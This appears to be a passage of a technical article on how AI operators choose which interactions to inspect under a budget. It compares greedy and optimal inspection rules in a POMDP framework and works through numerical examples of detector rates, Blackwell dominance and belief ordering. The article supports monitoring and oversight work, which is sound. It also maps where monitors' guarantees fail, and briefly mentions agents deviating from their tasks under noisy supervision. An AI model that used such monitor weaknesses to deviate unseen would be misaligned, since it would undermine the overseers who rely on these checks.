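# Greedy rules for choosing which AI interactions to inspect under a budget, and when they provably bound the best policy

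## What does a monitor with a limited budget have to decide, and what does a greedy rule do?

Companies that offer AI systems to the public monitor the traffic for people who use the system to do harm and for harmful behaviour by the system itself. Testing before release does not remove the need for monitoring. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, that some failures arise only once models are exposed to the full range of real use. The traffic is made up of interactions. An interaction is one conversation or one agent session, in which the model works through a task with tools such as a command line. In an inspection, a strong model or a person takes a costly look at an interaction or the account behind it. The inspection returns evidence of harm, but that evidence can be wrong.

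Operators can rarely afford to inspect every interaction. Running a second model of similar capability over all of them could double the cost (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*), and human reviewers are slower and more expensive than models. Operators can run a cheap automatic detector over all or most traffic and inspect only a small part of it. The detector's output is the screening score. IT Brief UK reported that five months of automatic monitoring at OpenAI, over tens of millions of internal coding sessions, produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts for staff to review, many of them from the company's own attack exercises.

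Harm is also rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand and were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. At that rate, a monitor picking conversations at random would read more than a thousand, on average, for each severe case it found.

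The monitor must repeatedly decide which interaction to inspect next. Each inspection may have a price, or there may be a fixed limit on the number of inspections. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) draws this distinction for audits in general. A price is simpler to analyse. A greedy rule, also called a myopic rule, picks whatever looks best now and ignores how that choice would affect what happens later, while an optimal rule plans ahead. Greedy rules are easy to compute and optimal ones usually are not, so it matters how much worse a greedy rule can perform.

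### From a screening score to a belief

The hidden state is whatever fact the monitor cannot see. It might be whether someone is now misusing an account, or it might be the AI's own conduct. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes a model of supervising AI agents in which an agent either executes its task honestly or deviates in one of two ways, and the supervisor has only noisy signals such as logs, test results and verifier output. The monitor's belief is the probability it assigns to each hidden state, given everything it has seen so far. With two possible states, harmful and benign, the belief is a single number $p$, the probability of harm.

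Bayes' rule gives the new belief when evidence arrives. Suppose a detector flags a harmful interaction with probability $h$ (the hit rate) and a benign one with probability $f$ (the false-alarm rate). After a flag, the belief moves from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{h\,p}{h\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

The probability that a flagged session is harmful depends heavily on the prior, as measured rates show. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe, a small classifier that computes a harm score from a large model's internal activations while the model runs. At one alarm threshold, the probe flagged 94.1% of the harmful held-out agent sessions and 5.44% of the benign ones. Sharma and colleagues' figure suggests one in a thousand as a round number for the prior probability of harm, though they measured a different harm. At that prior,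 100 of every 100,000 sessions are harmful, and the probe flags about 94 of them, along with about 5,435 of the 99,900 benign sessions. A flagged session is therefore harmful with probability 94/5,529, or 1.7%.

The flag raises the estimated probability of harm seventeenfold, but the session is still almost certainly harmless. In the test set, roughly 93% of the sessions flagged by the same detector were harmful, because about 45% of all the sessions there contained harm. An operator who reads a published hit rate as the chance that a flagged user is guilty will be wrong by a factor of about fifty.

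The false-alarm rate also depends on the traffic. On 3,217 benign coding sessions from another dataset, the same probe at the same threshold flagged only 0.56%. With that rate, and the same hit rate and prior, the probability that a flagged session is harmful would be about 14%. This figure is rough because only about 18 sessions were flagged. Alfano and colleagues found less favourable rates on the deployment data in their main test set, with 92.5% of harmful sessions caught and 6.93% of benign ones flagged.

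Beliefs also shift between observations, because the hidden state can change. If a benign account has a 0.5% chance of turning abusive before its next session, perhaps because someone steals the password, the earlier belief of 1.7% rises to 2.2% by the time that session starts. If the session passes without a flag, the belief drops to about 0.14%. This calculation assumes that an abusive account misbehaves in every session and that the detector's errors are independent from one session to the next. The second assumption is false for a professional penetration tester, whose legitimate work looks like an attack every day, and repeated flags would push the belief far too high.

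### The decision as a POMDP

A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, combines these pieces with actions and costs. A hidden state changes over time, and a decision maker acts on a belief about it. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) introduces the model with the example of a worn machine that a factory can replace or keep running. The same parts can describe an account on an AI service.

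| Element | Krishnamurthy's machine | An account on an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Worn or new | Abusive or benign |
| Action | Replace it or keep using it | Inspect it or let it pass |
| Observation | Quality of the product | Screening score or inspector's verdict |
| Transition probabilities | Chance that the machine deteriorates | Chance that the account turns abusive |
| Observation probabilities | How often each kind of machine makes a good product | Hit rate and false-alarm rate |
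| Cost | Running cost, or the price of a replacement | Harm done, plus the price of any inspection |

The right-hand column is an analogy. Researchers developed the theory for machines, radars and radio channels, and no published study has tested this version on real AI traffic.

In each period, the decision maker first chooses an action and incurs a cost. The state then changes, a noisy observation arrives, and the decision maker updates its belief with Bayes' rule. In many sensor problems, the action affects only what the decision maker sees. For example, a radar beam does not alter an aircraft's course. An inspection that ends in a suspended account also changes the state, as replacing the machine does.

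A policy is a rule that maps each belief to an action. It does not need the full history of scores and inspections, which grows without end, because the belief carries everything in that history that bears on the future. The optimal policy has the lowest expected total cost over the whole horizon, the number of periods that count. The value function $J_k(b)$ is the lowest expected cost achievable from period $k$ onward, starting from belief $b$. Bellman's equation links each period's value function to the next one:

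$$J_k(b) = \min_{u}\Big\{\underbrace{C(b,u)}_{\text{immediate}} + \underbrace{\sum_{y}\sigma(b,y,u)\,J_{k+1}\big(T(b,y,u)\big)}_{\text{future}}\Big\}$$

Here $u$ is an action, $C(b,u)$ is its expected cost in the present period, $y$ is a possible observation, $\sigma(b,y,u)$ is the probability of that observation, and $T(b,y,u)$ is the belief that would follow it. The best achievable cost from now on is the minimum, over all actions, of the action's cost this period plus the average cost of continuing as well as possible afterwards. One solves the equation backwards from the last period.

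The greedy policy keeps the immediate term and drops the future term. At each belief it takes the action with the smallest $C(b,u)$ or, in problems stated as gains, the largest immediate expected gain. It therefore leaves out the action's effect on the hidden state, such as the abuse that a suspension prevents next month. It also leaves out the value of knowing more, since a better belief leads to better choices later.

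### Why the optimal policy is hard to compute

Bellman's equation can be solved directly for small problems, but the number of contingent plans grows too quickly for larger ones. Each plan fixes an action now and a further action for every observation that might follow. According to Krishnamurthy, each step back in time turns a set of $n$ plans into as many as $U n^{Y}$, where $U$ is the number of actions and $Y$ the number of possible observations. With two actions and two observations, there can be 2 plans for one period, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. An algorithm can discard plans that are never the best at any belief, but in the worst case there are none to discard.

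For a single account with two states, this is easy to handle, because the belief is one number between 0 and 1 and a fine grid can approximate it. The problem is much harder when accounts compete for the same inspectors, because twenty accounts, each abusive or benign, have more than a million joint states.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. Most computer scientists expect such problems to have no fast algorithm. The difficulty comes from partial observation, because the same problem can be solved in polynomial time when the decision maker can see the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that an optimal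 policy most likely cannot be implemented efficiently in real time, even if the operator can compute for as long as it likes beforehand.

Even modest versions of the question are hard. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) restates an earlier result that, when costs are never negative, it is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE) to decide whether some policy has an expected total cost of zero over a number of periods no larger than the number of states. For a monitor, this would mean deciding whether any policy is certain to avoid all harm over a short stretch. These are worst-case results. A particular monitoring problem may have structure that makes it easy, and the theory of greedy rules is largely a search for such structure.

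### A five-period example

An account is either abusive, with probability $p$, or benign, and its type never changes. Five periods remain. Each period of abuse adds 4 to the total loss. An inspection adds 1, is always accurate, and stops any abuse from the next period on. Only inspections provide evidence, so the monitor's belief that the account is abusive stays at $p$ until it inspects.

In its most literal form, the greedy policy minimizes only the immediate expected cost. That cost is $4p$ for letting the account pass and $1 + 4p$ for inspecting it, because this period's abuse happens either way. Inspecting has the higher immediate cost at every belief, and its only benefit is to reduce future costs, which the policy ignores. The policy therefore never inspects, even when abuse is certain.

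A more sensible greedy rule, the one-period rule, counts the harm averted in the next period as part of the immediate gain. The gain from inspecting is then $4p - 1$, so the rule inspects when $p$ exceeds 0.25. The two versions differ only in when they count the averted harm, but this determines whether the greedy rule is useless or merely cautious. In *Myopic Bounds for Optimal Policy of POMDPs*, Krishnamurthy and Pareek (2014) make such changes systematically, rewriting the costs in ways that improve the greedy policy and leave the optimal one unchanged.

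Under the optimal policy, the value of an inspection includes every period of abuse it can still prevent. An inspection in the first period can prevent four, worth $16p$ in expectation, so the policy inspects when $p$ exceeds 1/16. Waiting never helps, because each period of delay adds $4p$ to the expected loss and brings no new evidence.

| Period | Periods of abuse an inspection can prevent | Optimal policy inspects when $p$ exceeds | One-period rule inspects when $p$ exceeds |
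|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0 | never | never |

With $p = 0.1$, we can solve Bellman's equation backwards from period 5, where an inspection can prevent nothing and the cost is 0.4. In each earlier period, inspecting costs 1.4 in total. Letting the account pass in period 4 costs 0.4 now and 0.4 later, or 0.8, so passing is better. Passing is also better in period 3, where it costs 1.2. In period 2 passing costs 1.6, so inspecting is better. In period 1 passing costs 0.4 plus the 1.4 of the best continuation, or 1.8, so inspecting is better there too.

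The one-period rule lets the account pass in period 1 because 0.1 is below 0.25. The belief never changes, so the rule lets the account pass in every later period too, for an expected cost of 2.0, 43% above the optimum. A belief in the gap between 1/16 and 1/4 is not unusual. The belief of roughly 14% after a flag on a coding session would fall in that gap if the costs were the same as in the example.

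All of this loss comes from undercounting the harm that an inspection prevents. The future term also includes the value of partial knowledge, which the example leaves out because its inspections are perfect and one is enough to find the answer.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Theorems about greedy rules provide three kinds of guarantee. A policy bound is a proof that the optimal action always lies on one side of the greedy action. The table shows that the one-period rule has such a bound, since the optimal policy inspects whenever the rule does. An operator with a belief of 0.3 in the first four periods therefore knows that inspecting is optimal without having to compute the optimal policy. At a belief of 0.1, the bound doesn't determine the optimal action.

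Exact optimality is a stronger property, which requires the greedy action to be optimal at every belief. The example has this property when the horizon is shortened to two periods, because only one later period remains to protect and the one-period rule counts it in full.

An approximation guarantee is a proof that the greedy policy achieves at least a stated fraction of the optimal gain, whatever actions the two policies choose at particular beliefs. No positive fraction works for the five-period example, because at $p = 0.1$ the optimal policy saves 0.6 compared with never inspecting and the one-period rule saves nothing. Yet the same rule's total cost is never more than 2.5 times the optimum, so it matters whether a theorem is about gains or costs. Neither kind of guarantee is likely for POMDPs in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*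 reports that, for several versions of the problem, fast algorithms either cannot guarantee a result within a constant factor of the optimum or could do so only if widely held beliefs about computational complexity were false. Any approximation guarantee for a greedy rule therefore has to rely on special features of the problem.

A policy bound alone does not determine how much worse the greedy rule performs than the optimal policy. If the example runs for $N$ periods instead of five, the bound still holds, because the optimal policy still inspects whenever the one-period greedy rule does. Just below $p = 0.25$, however, the greedy rule's expected loss is about $N$ and the optimal policy's is about 2, so the ratio is 2.5 for five periods and 25 for fifty. The bound shows that the greedy rule errs only by inspecting too little. The harm from those mistakes depends on how often the belief enters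 the region where the two policies differ and how much each mistake there adds to the loss.

Krishnamurthy (2017), in *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing*, proves a policy bound for choosing between sensors but notes that the greedy policy still has a higher cost than the optimal one. The theorem does not give the size of this gap, so the operator has to find it separately. Simulation can estimate the greedy policy's cost, and because no policy can beat the optimal one, that estimate is an upper bound on the optimal cost. Bounding the gap also requires a lower bound on the optimal cost.

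Krishnamurthy and Pareek built such a floor by assuming the lowest possible cost wherever their upper and lower greedy bounds disagreed. In one of their examples, which has ten hidden states and gives future costs little weight, the two bounds agreed on 64% of the possible beliefs, and so determined the optimal action there. That share does not depend on how noisy the observations are, but the loss does. For starting beliefs outside the agreed region, with an arbitrary action wherever the bounds disagreed, the calculated upper limit on the loss was 13% with one kind of observation and 454% with another. The true losses may be much smaller, but an operator who knew only the policy bounds could not have told the two cases apart.

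## If a thorough inspection has the lower immediate cost, is it always the right choice?

An operator can often inspect an interaction in more than one way. A small model can skim the end of a transcript, or a large model can read all of it and the account's history. Suppose that at the current belief a greedy rule picks the thorough mode, because the mistakes it prevents in this period outweigh its higher fee. It seems the thorough mode must then also be better in the long run, since it leaves the monitor better informed.

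Krishnamurthy proves in notes from 2017 that this reasoning is correct under three conditions, which concern how informative the two modes are, what the immediate cost includes, and whether inspecting changes the hidden state. In a 2015 tutorial, Krishnamurthy traces the method to a 1980 paper by White and Harrington. The theorem is about sensors such as radars, and no published study has tested it on accounts and reviewers.

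### Ranking two modes by how informative they are

Let $B(u)$ be the table of outcome probabilities for mode $u$, with a row for each hidden state and a column for each outcome. Mode 2 is a full review that flags 90% of harmful interactions and 10% of benign ones. Mode 1 is a skim. Suppose the skim behaves exactly like a full review whose flags go missing one time in five:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.28\\0.08&0.92\end{pmatrix}}_{B(1)}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}}_{B(2)}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{R}$$

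In $B(1)$ and $B(2)$, the top row is for harmful interactions and the left column is for flags. The matrix $R$ changes a flag from the full review into a clearance with probability 0.2 and leaves clearances unchanged. Mode 2 Blackwell-dominates mode 1 when mode 1's output is a garbled copy of mode 2's, meaning that a matrix like $R$, with no negative entries and rows that each sum to one, converts mode 2's output probabilities into mode 1's.

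The skim has a lower false-alarm rate than the full review, 8% against 10%, but an operator with the full review can get the skim's error rates by ignoring one flag in five at random. The full review can therefore do everything the skim can, which means it Blackwell-dominates the skim. In decisions based on beliefs, Blackwell dominance is equivalent to being at least as useful whatever the stakes, a result that *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) credits to papers Blackwell published in 1951 and 1953.

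The beliefs that each mode produces also show which one dominates. From a belief of 0.5, the full review leads to 0.9 after a flag and 0.1 after a clearance, while the skim leads to 0.9 after a flag and 0.233 after a clearance. With two hidden states and two outcomes, one mode dominates another exactly when the interval between its two possible beliefs contains the other's interval. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) uses this comparison for binary signals. The full review dominates here because its interval, from 0.1 to 0.9, contains the skim's, from 0.233 to 0.9.

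### The theorem and its proof

Krishnamurthy's monitor minimises its expected total cost over an infinite horizon. A discount factor $\rho$, below one, makes each period's costs count for less than those of the period before. The theorem has three premises:

- For each mode, the immediate cost $C(p,u)$ is concave in the belief, which means that its graph never falls below the straight line between two of its points.
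- Mode 2 Blackwell-dominates mode 1.
- The hidden state changes with the same probabilities under both modes.

Then the optimal policy uses mode 2 at every belief where $C(p,2)<C(p,1)$. Where mode 2 has the higher immediate cost, the theorem does not determine the optimal action. The hidden state can take any number of values. The result also extends to a ladder of modes, such as a small model, a large model and a person, if each mode dominates the one below it. *Convex Stochastic Dominance in Bayesian Localization, Filtering and Controlled Sensing POMDPs* (Krishnamurthy, 2019) states that the optimal mode is then always at least as high on the ladder as the greedy one.

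The proof first shows that the value function $J$ is concave. If a fair coin toss decides whether the monitor's belief should be 0.1 or 0.9, a monitor that doesn't see the result has a belief of 0.5. A monitor that sees the result can do at least as well on average, because it can ignore the result and, with concave immediate costs, its average cost is no higher. The average of $J(0.1)$ and $J(0.9)$ is therefore no higher than $J(0.5)$. The same argument works for any two beliefs and any coin, fair or biased.

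Next, every belief that the skim can produce is an average of beliefs that the full review could have produced. From a starting belief of 0.5, the skim clears an interaction with probability 0.6. Five-sixths of those clearances correspond to a full review that would have cleared the interaction, giving a belief of 0.1, and one-sixth to a missing flag, giving 0.9. The weighted average is 0.233, the skim's belief after a clearance. In general, if $y_1$ and $y_2$ are outcomes of modes 1 and 2,

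$$T(p,y_1,1)=\sum_{y_2} w(y_2\mid y_1)\,T(p,y_2,2),\qquad w(y_2\mid y_1)=\frac{\sigma(p,y_2,2)\,R_{y_2y_1}}{\sigma(p,y_1,1)}.$$

Here $T$ and $\sigma$ are as in Bellman's equation, and the weights $w$ sum to one.

Jensen's inequality says that a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function. Applying it to $J$ for each outcome of mode 1, and then averaging over those outcomes, gives

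$$\sum_{y_1}\sigma(p,y_1,1)\,J\big(T(p,y_1,1)\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{y_2}\sigma(p,y_2,2)\,J\big(T(p,y_2,2)\big).$$

The expected future cost is thus at least as high after a skim as after a full review. Suppose the future cost is $10p(1-p)$. After a full review from 0.5, it is 0.9 whichever outcome occurs. After a skim, it averages $0.4\times 0.9+0.6\times 1.79$, or 1.43. If the full review also has the lower immediate cost, its total cost is lower, which completes the proof.

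The bound is practical because it doesn't require computing $J$. An operator needs only the two immediate costs and the knowledge that one mode dominates the other. Krishnamurthy's tutorial notes that, with so few assumptions, the bound works in only one direction. Bounds from both sides need more assumptions about the model.

### Inspecting or not looking at all

Skipping an inspection also counts as a mode. Its outcome has the same probabilities in every hidden state, so it carries no information. Any inspection, however poor, dominates skipping, because the monitor can replace the verdict with random noise. This remains true if a screening score arrives whether or not the monitor inspects, because the monitor can discard the verdict and keep the score. The dominance premise therefore holds automatically when the choice is between inspecting and skipping.

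Krishnamurthy's notes discuss a sensor that can either measure the state or predict it without measuring. Measuring has a high cost and can reveal the sensor to its target. The notes suggest immediate costs that increase with uncertainty, such as the expected squared error of the monitor's estimate. For two states this error is $2p(1-p)$, which is zero when the monitor is certain and largest at $p=0.5$. Measuring and predicting can each have their own weight on the error and their own added cost.

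Take a weight of 5 and no fee for skipping, and a weight of 2 and a fee of 1 for inspecting. The immediate costs are then

$$C(p,\text{skip})=10\,p(1-p),\qquad C(p,\text{inspect})=1+4\,p(1-p).$$

Inspecting has the lower immediate cost when $6p(1-p)>1$, or for $p$ between about 0.21 and 0.79, so the greedy rule inspects in that range. Because both costs are concave, the optimal policy also inspects there, for any discount factor and any level of inspection noise.

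The greedy rule can be wrong outside the range. Suppose two periods remain, the account's type is fixed, costs are undiscounted, and an inspection is right 90% of the time. At $p=0.15$, skipping costs 1.28 now and inspecting costs 1.51, so the greedy rule skips. The belief stays at 0.15 and the rule skips again, for a total of 2.55. If the monitor inspects first, a flag raises the belief to 0.61 and a clearance lowers it to 0.02. The expected cost of the second period then falls to 0.58, for a total of 2.09. Skipping first saves 0.24 immediately but adds 0.70 to the expected cost of the second period.

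The optimal policy can inspect over a much wider range than the greedy one. If inspections always give the right answer by the end of the period, and $N$ periods remain, the optimal policy inspects when $p(1-p)$ exceeds $1/(10N-4)$. For one period, this is the greedy range. For two periods, the range is 0.07 to 0.93, and for ten, it is about 0.01 to 0.99. The theorem's guarantee covers the same range, 0.21 to 0.79, in all these cases.

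### What the immediate cost has to contain

The theorem doesn't guarantee an inspection at any belief in the five-period example if we use the literal immediate costs. Those costs are straight lines, which count as concave, but inspecting never has the lower immediate cost. The same is true whenever the immediate cost of an inspection includes its fee but none of its benefits.

Penalizing uncertainty avoids this only if the penalty is large enough. With weights that give penalties of $10p(1-p)$ and $4p(1-p)$, an inspection reduces the penalty by at most 1.5, at $p=0.5$, so the bound is empty again if the fee is 1.5 or more. The problem is worse at the low beliefs typical of monitoring. At the 1.7% belief that followed a probe's flag, the reduction is only 0.10.

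Even that figure is too generous, because the weights assume that an inspection removes 60% of the uncertainty at every belief. An inspection with 90% accuracy removes 64% of the uncertainty when $p$ is 0.5, but only about 11% when $p$ is 0.017, because most flags at such a low belief are false alarms. The greedy rule would inspect only if the fee were below 0.02.

Squared error also treats a missed attack and a false accusation as equally bad. An operator can instead use the cost of the decision that the inspection informs. Suppose that in each session the monitor must either release the model's output or withhold it. Releasing harmful output costs 100 and withholding harmless output costs 2. Without an inspection, the better of the two decisions costs

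$$C(p,\text{skip})=\min\{100p,\;2(1-p)\}.$$

With an inspection, the monitor pays the fee and then makes the better decision for each verdict. Both costs are still concave, because the minimum of straight lines is concave and so is a sum of such minimums. The verdict here is about the current session, not the next one as in Krishnamurthy's model, but the same proof applies.

At a belief of 1.7%, skipping now costs 1.70. With a fee of 1 and 90% accuracy, inspecting costs 1.37, so the greedy rule inspects, and the theorem guarantees that the optimal policy does too. With these numbers, the greedy rule inspects between about 1.3% and 6.8%. Below that range, it releases the output unread, and above that range, it withholds the output without inspecting it. The optimal policy may still inspect outside the range, because a verdict on this session is also evidence about the account's next one.

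The theorem holds for any concave cost, even a badly chosen one, so the bound is only as useful as the operator's account of what a mistake costs.

Some realistic costs are not concave. Suppose that an operator must file an expensive report whenever its belief that an account is harmful reaches 50%, and pays nothing otherwise. If its belief is 30% and it doesn't inspect, it pays nothing. An inspection with 90% accuracy would have a 34% chance of producing a flag, which would raise the belief to 79% and trigger the report. More information makes the operator worse off, so it has a reason not to inspect, and the proof fails at its first step.

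### Inspections that change the account

Krishnamurthy's tutorial uses the term controlled sensing for problems in which the decision maker controls the noise in its observations but not the system it observes. The theorem is about problems of this kind. Its proof compares what two modes would reveal about the same future, so it fails if the choice of mode changes that future. This happens when an inspection leads to a ban, or when a user notices the inspection and responds to it.

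When the proof fails, its conclusion can be false too. With the earlier costs of $10p(1-p)$ for skipping and $1+4p(1-p)$ for inspecting, two periods left, 90% accuracy and a belief of 0.3, inspecting costs 1.84 now and skipping costs 2.10, so the greedy rule inspects. Now suppose that every flag in the first period triggers an automatic ban, and that banning a benign user costs 40 in the second. The chance of a wrongful ban is 7%, which adds 2.8 to the expected cost of inspecting and brings it to at least 4.64. Skipping now and inspecting in the last period, when a ban has no later cost, is better because it costs 3.94 in total.

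Bans can also count in favour of inspection. In the five-period example, an inspection stopped the abuse without harming anyone. The theorem doesn't establish the policy bound in that example, so it had to be calculated separately.

One remedy is to model the ban as a separate decision. If the monitor may ban an account at any belief, with or without an inspection, the dynamics depend on the ban and not on the inspection. The Jensen argument then holds for each choice about the ban, so inspecting is optimal if it has the lower immediate cost under every such choice. This remedy fails if the operator's rules allow a ban only after an inspection, because skipping the inspection then rules out a ban.

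### Detectors that cannot be ranked

Two imperfect detectors are often incomparable. For example, the full review catches 90% of harmful interactions with a 10% false-alarm rate, while a stricter detector catches 60% with a 1% false-alarm rate. Starting from a belief of 0.5, the full review moves the belief to 0.1 or 0.9, and the stricter detector moves it to 0.29 or 0.98. Neither interval contains the other, so neither detector dominates.

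If 10% of interactions are harmful and the operator blocks whatever the detector flags, the full review is better when a missed harm is more than 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful block. At lower ratios, the stricter detector is better. The theorem gives no ranking of the two that holds for every possible future, even at a belief where one has the lower immediate cost.

The usual tool for comparing detectors that produce a score is the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold moves. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) explains that if one detector's curve lies above another's everywhere, any decision maker prefers it, whatever the losses and the cutoff. It also develops a statistical test for this condition, which an operator can run on labelled data. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) shows that, with two hypotheses,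 a higher ROC curve implies Blackwell dominance, which is the theorem's premise. If the curves cross, no ranking holds for every decision.

A single summary number cannot replace this comparison. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people who learned to judge images of blood cells, makes this point about resolution, a standard measure of how well probability judgments separate positive cases from negative ones. Two sets of judgments with the same resolution can support opposite decisions when the threshold for intervening changes.

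Krishnamurthy's 2019 paper offers another route to the bound, through convex stochastic dominance. One detector has this property over another if, for every convex function $\phi$ and every starting belief, the expected value of $\phi$ applied to the monitor's updated estimate is at least as high. Put simply, its estimates are more spread out around the same average. The paper gives sufficient conditions that an operator can check directly from the outcome probabilities, without searching for a matrix $R$:

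- Higher outcomes are always stronger evidence of harm, for both detectors.
- For any pair of cutoffs, the weaker detector's chance of a reading at or below its cutoff, minus the stronger one's, changes sign at most once, from negative to positive, as the state becomes more harmful.
- The stronger detector's lowest and highest outcomes are at least as telling as the weaker one's.

When these conditions hold and there are only two hidden states, the greedy policy bounds the optimal one just as it does under Blackwell dominance. This result covers no pairs of detectors that Blackwell dominance cannot already rank, although Krishnamurthy presents it as an extension to such pairs. With two states, the monitor's estimate is its belief, and *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) states, as a well-known result, that one detector then Blackwell-dominates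 another exactly when it produces more spread-out beliefs with the same average.

One of the paper's examples confirms this. It compares a two-outcome detector that is right 80% of the time with a three-outcome detector whose probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0 in one state and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in the other. The paper lists the pair as lacking Blackwell dominance, but a suitable $R$ exists. It maps the three outcomes to the weaker detector's first outcome with probabilities 1, 1/3 and 1/21, respectively. That first outcome then has probability $0.7+0.3/3=0.8$ in one state and $0.1+0.2/3+0.7/21=0.2$ in the other, which matches the weaker detector.

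The paper also says that Blackwell dominance generally does not carry over from one observation to several. It does carry over when the observations are independent and of the same state, because the monitor can garble each one separately.

With three or more states, the conditions cover pairs that Blackwell dominance leaves out, and the paper gives valid examples. But its theorem about greedy policies applies only to two states, because with more states the value function depends on the whole belief and not on a single average. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a monitor that distinguishes benign, careless and malicious users. This makes the 2019 result a convenient test for dominance in the two-state case, and the stricter detector in the example above still has no ranking against the full review.

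An operator can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping more information. A raw score dominates any flag made from it, because thresholding garbles the score. Running two incomparable detectors together gives a mode that dominates each of them, because the monitor can always discard one reading. The theorem then applies to the choice between the pair and either detector alone, with the pair's immediate cost covering both detectors.

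## Can greedy rules bound the optimal policy from above and below?

Blackwell dominance bounds the optimal policy on one side only, and only when the actions leave the account unchanged. Operators can also change an account by restricting it, for example by switching off its tools or forcing a new login, which makes a stolen account less likely to stay abusive. For actions like these, a different theorem can bound the optimal policy from both above and below.

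The theorem requires the hidden states to be ordered from least to most harmful, and the actions by how harmful a state they tend to leave behind. Here, restricting the account is action 1 and letting it pass is action 2. An upper bound is a greedy rule whose action number is never below the optimal one, so the optimal policy restricts wherever this rule does. A lower bound is one whose action number is never above the optimal one, so the optimal policy lets the account pass wherever this rule does. Where the two rules agree, the operator knows the optimal action without solving Bellman's equation.

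Krishnamurthy and Pareek proved the theorem for general POMDPs and tested it on small numerical models. Applying it to accounts is again an untested analogy.

### Ranking beliefs

With two hidden states, the probability of harm is enough to rank every account. With three states, such as benign, suspicious and abusive, some pairs of beliefs have no clear ranking. The theorem uses the monotone likelihood ratio (MLR) order, in which belief $b'$ dominates belief $b$ if the ratio $b'(i)/b(i)$ never falls as the state $i$ gets worse.

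Suppose account A is benign, suspicious or abusive with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and account B with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Dividing B's probabilities by A's gives 0.78, 2.5 and 5. These ratios increase with severity, so B dominates A. An account with probabilities 0.92, 0.04 and 0.04 can't be ranked against A, because its ratios are 1.02, 0.5 and 2, which fall and then rise.

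Bayes' rule preserves this order. New evidence multiplies both beliefs by the same likelihood in each state and then rescales them, so the ratio of one belief to the other changes by the same factor in every state. Bayes' rule does not always preserve the more familiar first-order stochastic dominance, which requires only that the probability of "this state or worse" be at least as high under one belief as under the other, for every state.

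An example in Krishnamurthy's tutorial is easily adapted to accounts. One account is equally likely to be in each of the three states, and another has probabilities 0, 2/3 and 1/3, so the second looks worse. Both then produce evidence that benign accounts never produce and the other two kinds produce equally often. The first account's probabilities become 0, 1/2 and 1/2, while the second's don't change, so the first now looks worse.

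A matrix of probabilities is totally positive of order 2, or TP2, if each row dominates the row above it in the MLR order. Equivalently, every two-by-two determinant taken from its rows and columns, in their original order, is at least zero. The following matrices all have this property:

$$P(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.045&0.005\\0.70&0.25&0.05\\0.50&0.35&0.15\end{pmatrix}\quad P(2)=\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0.08&0.02\\0.30&0.50&0.20\\0.05&0.25&0.70\end{pmatrix}\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.80&0.15&0.05\\0.50&0.30&0.20\\0.20&0.30&0.50\end{pmatrix}$$

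The rows stand for benign, suspicious and abusive accounts. $P(1)$ gives the next-state probabilities after a restriction, and $P(2)$ gives them when the account passes. $B$ gives the probabilities of a low, medium or high screening score, which arrives under either action.

Both parts of the condition can fail in practice. If skilled abusers disguise their work, they might get low, medium and high scores with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Dividing these by the suspicious row gives 1.2, 0.83 and 0.75, so a high score would suggest a careless user rather than an abuser. The transition matrix fails its part of the condition if abusive accounts return to normal faster than suspicious ones, perhaps because owners notice a theft and reclaim the account.

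### Lovejoy's conditions and their repair

An early paper, *Structural Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (1979), covered only two states and actions meant mainly to improve a system, such as maintenance, and reported difficulties with three or more states. Lovejoy (1987), in *Some Monotonicity Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, gave general conditions under which the optimal value is monotone in the MLR order and an easily calculated function bounds the optimal policy from below. Rieder (1991) also gave conditions for a lower bound.

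Krishnamurthy and Pareek showed that only trivial models satisfy these conditions. Lovejoy's conditions require, among other things, that the transition matrix of each action dominate that of the previous action in a strong sense. If we divide $P(2)$ by $P(1)$ entry by entry, the ratios must rise along every row and down every column. In the account example, the ratios in the first column fall from 0.95 to 0.43 to 0.10, so the example doesn't meet the conditions.

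Other numbers would not help, because the condition can hold only if the two matrices are equal, or if all the rows within each matrix are the same, so that the current state has no influence on the next one. Each row of $P(2)$ sums to one, so the ratios in each row, weighted by the entries of $P(1)$, average one. If every ratio rose from one row to the next, and the weights also shifted towards the columns with larger ratios, the average would have to rise too, but it is always one. The same argument applies to the observation matrices, where identical rows mean that the observations carry no information.

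The repair keeps only what the proof needs, which is a comparison of two actions taken from the same belief. Krishnamurthy and Pareek's theorem has five assumptions:

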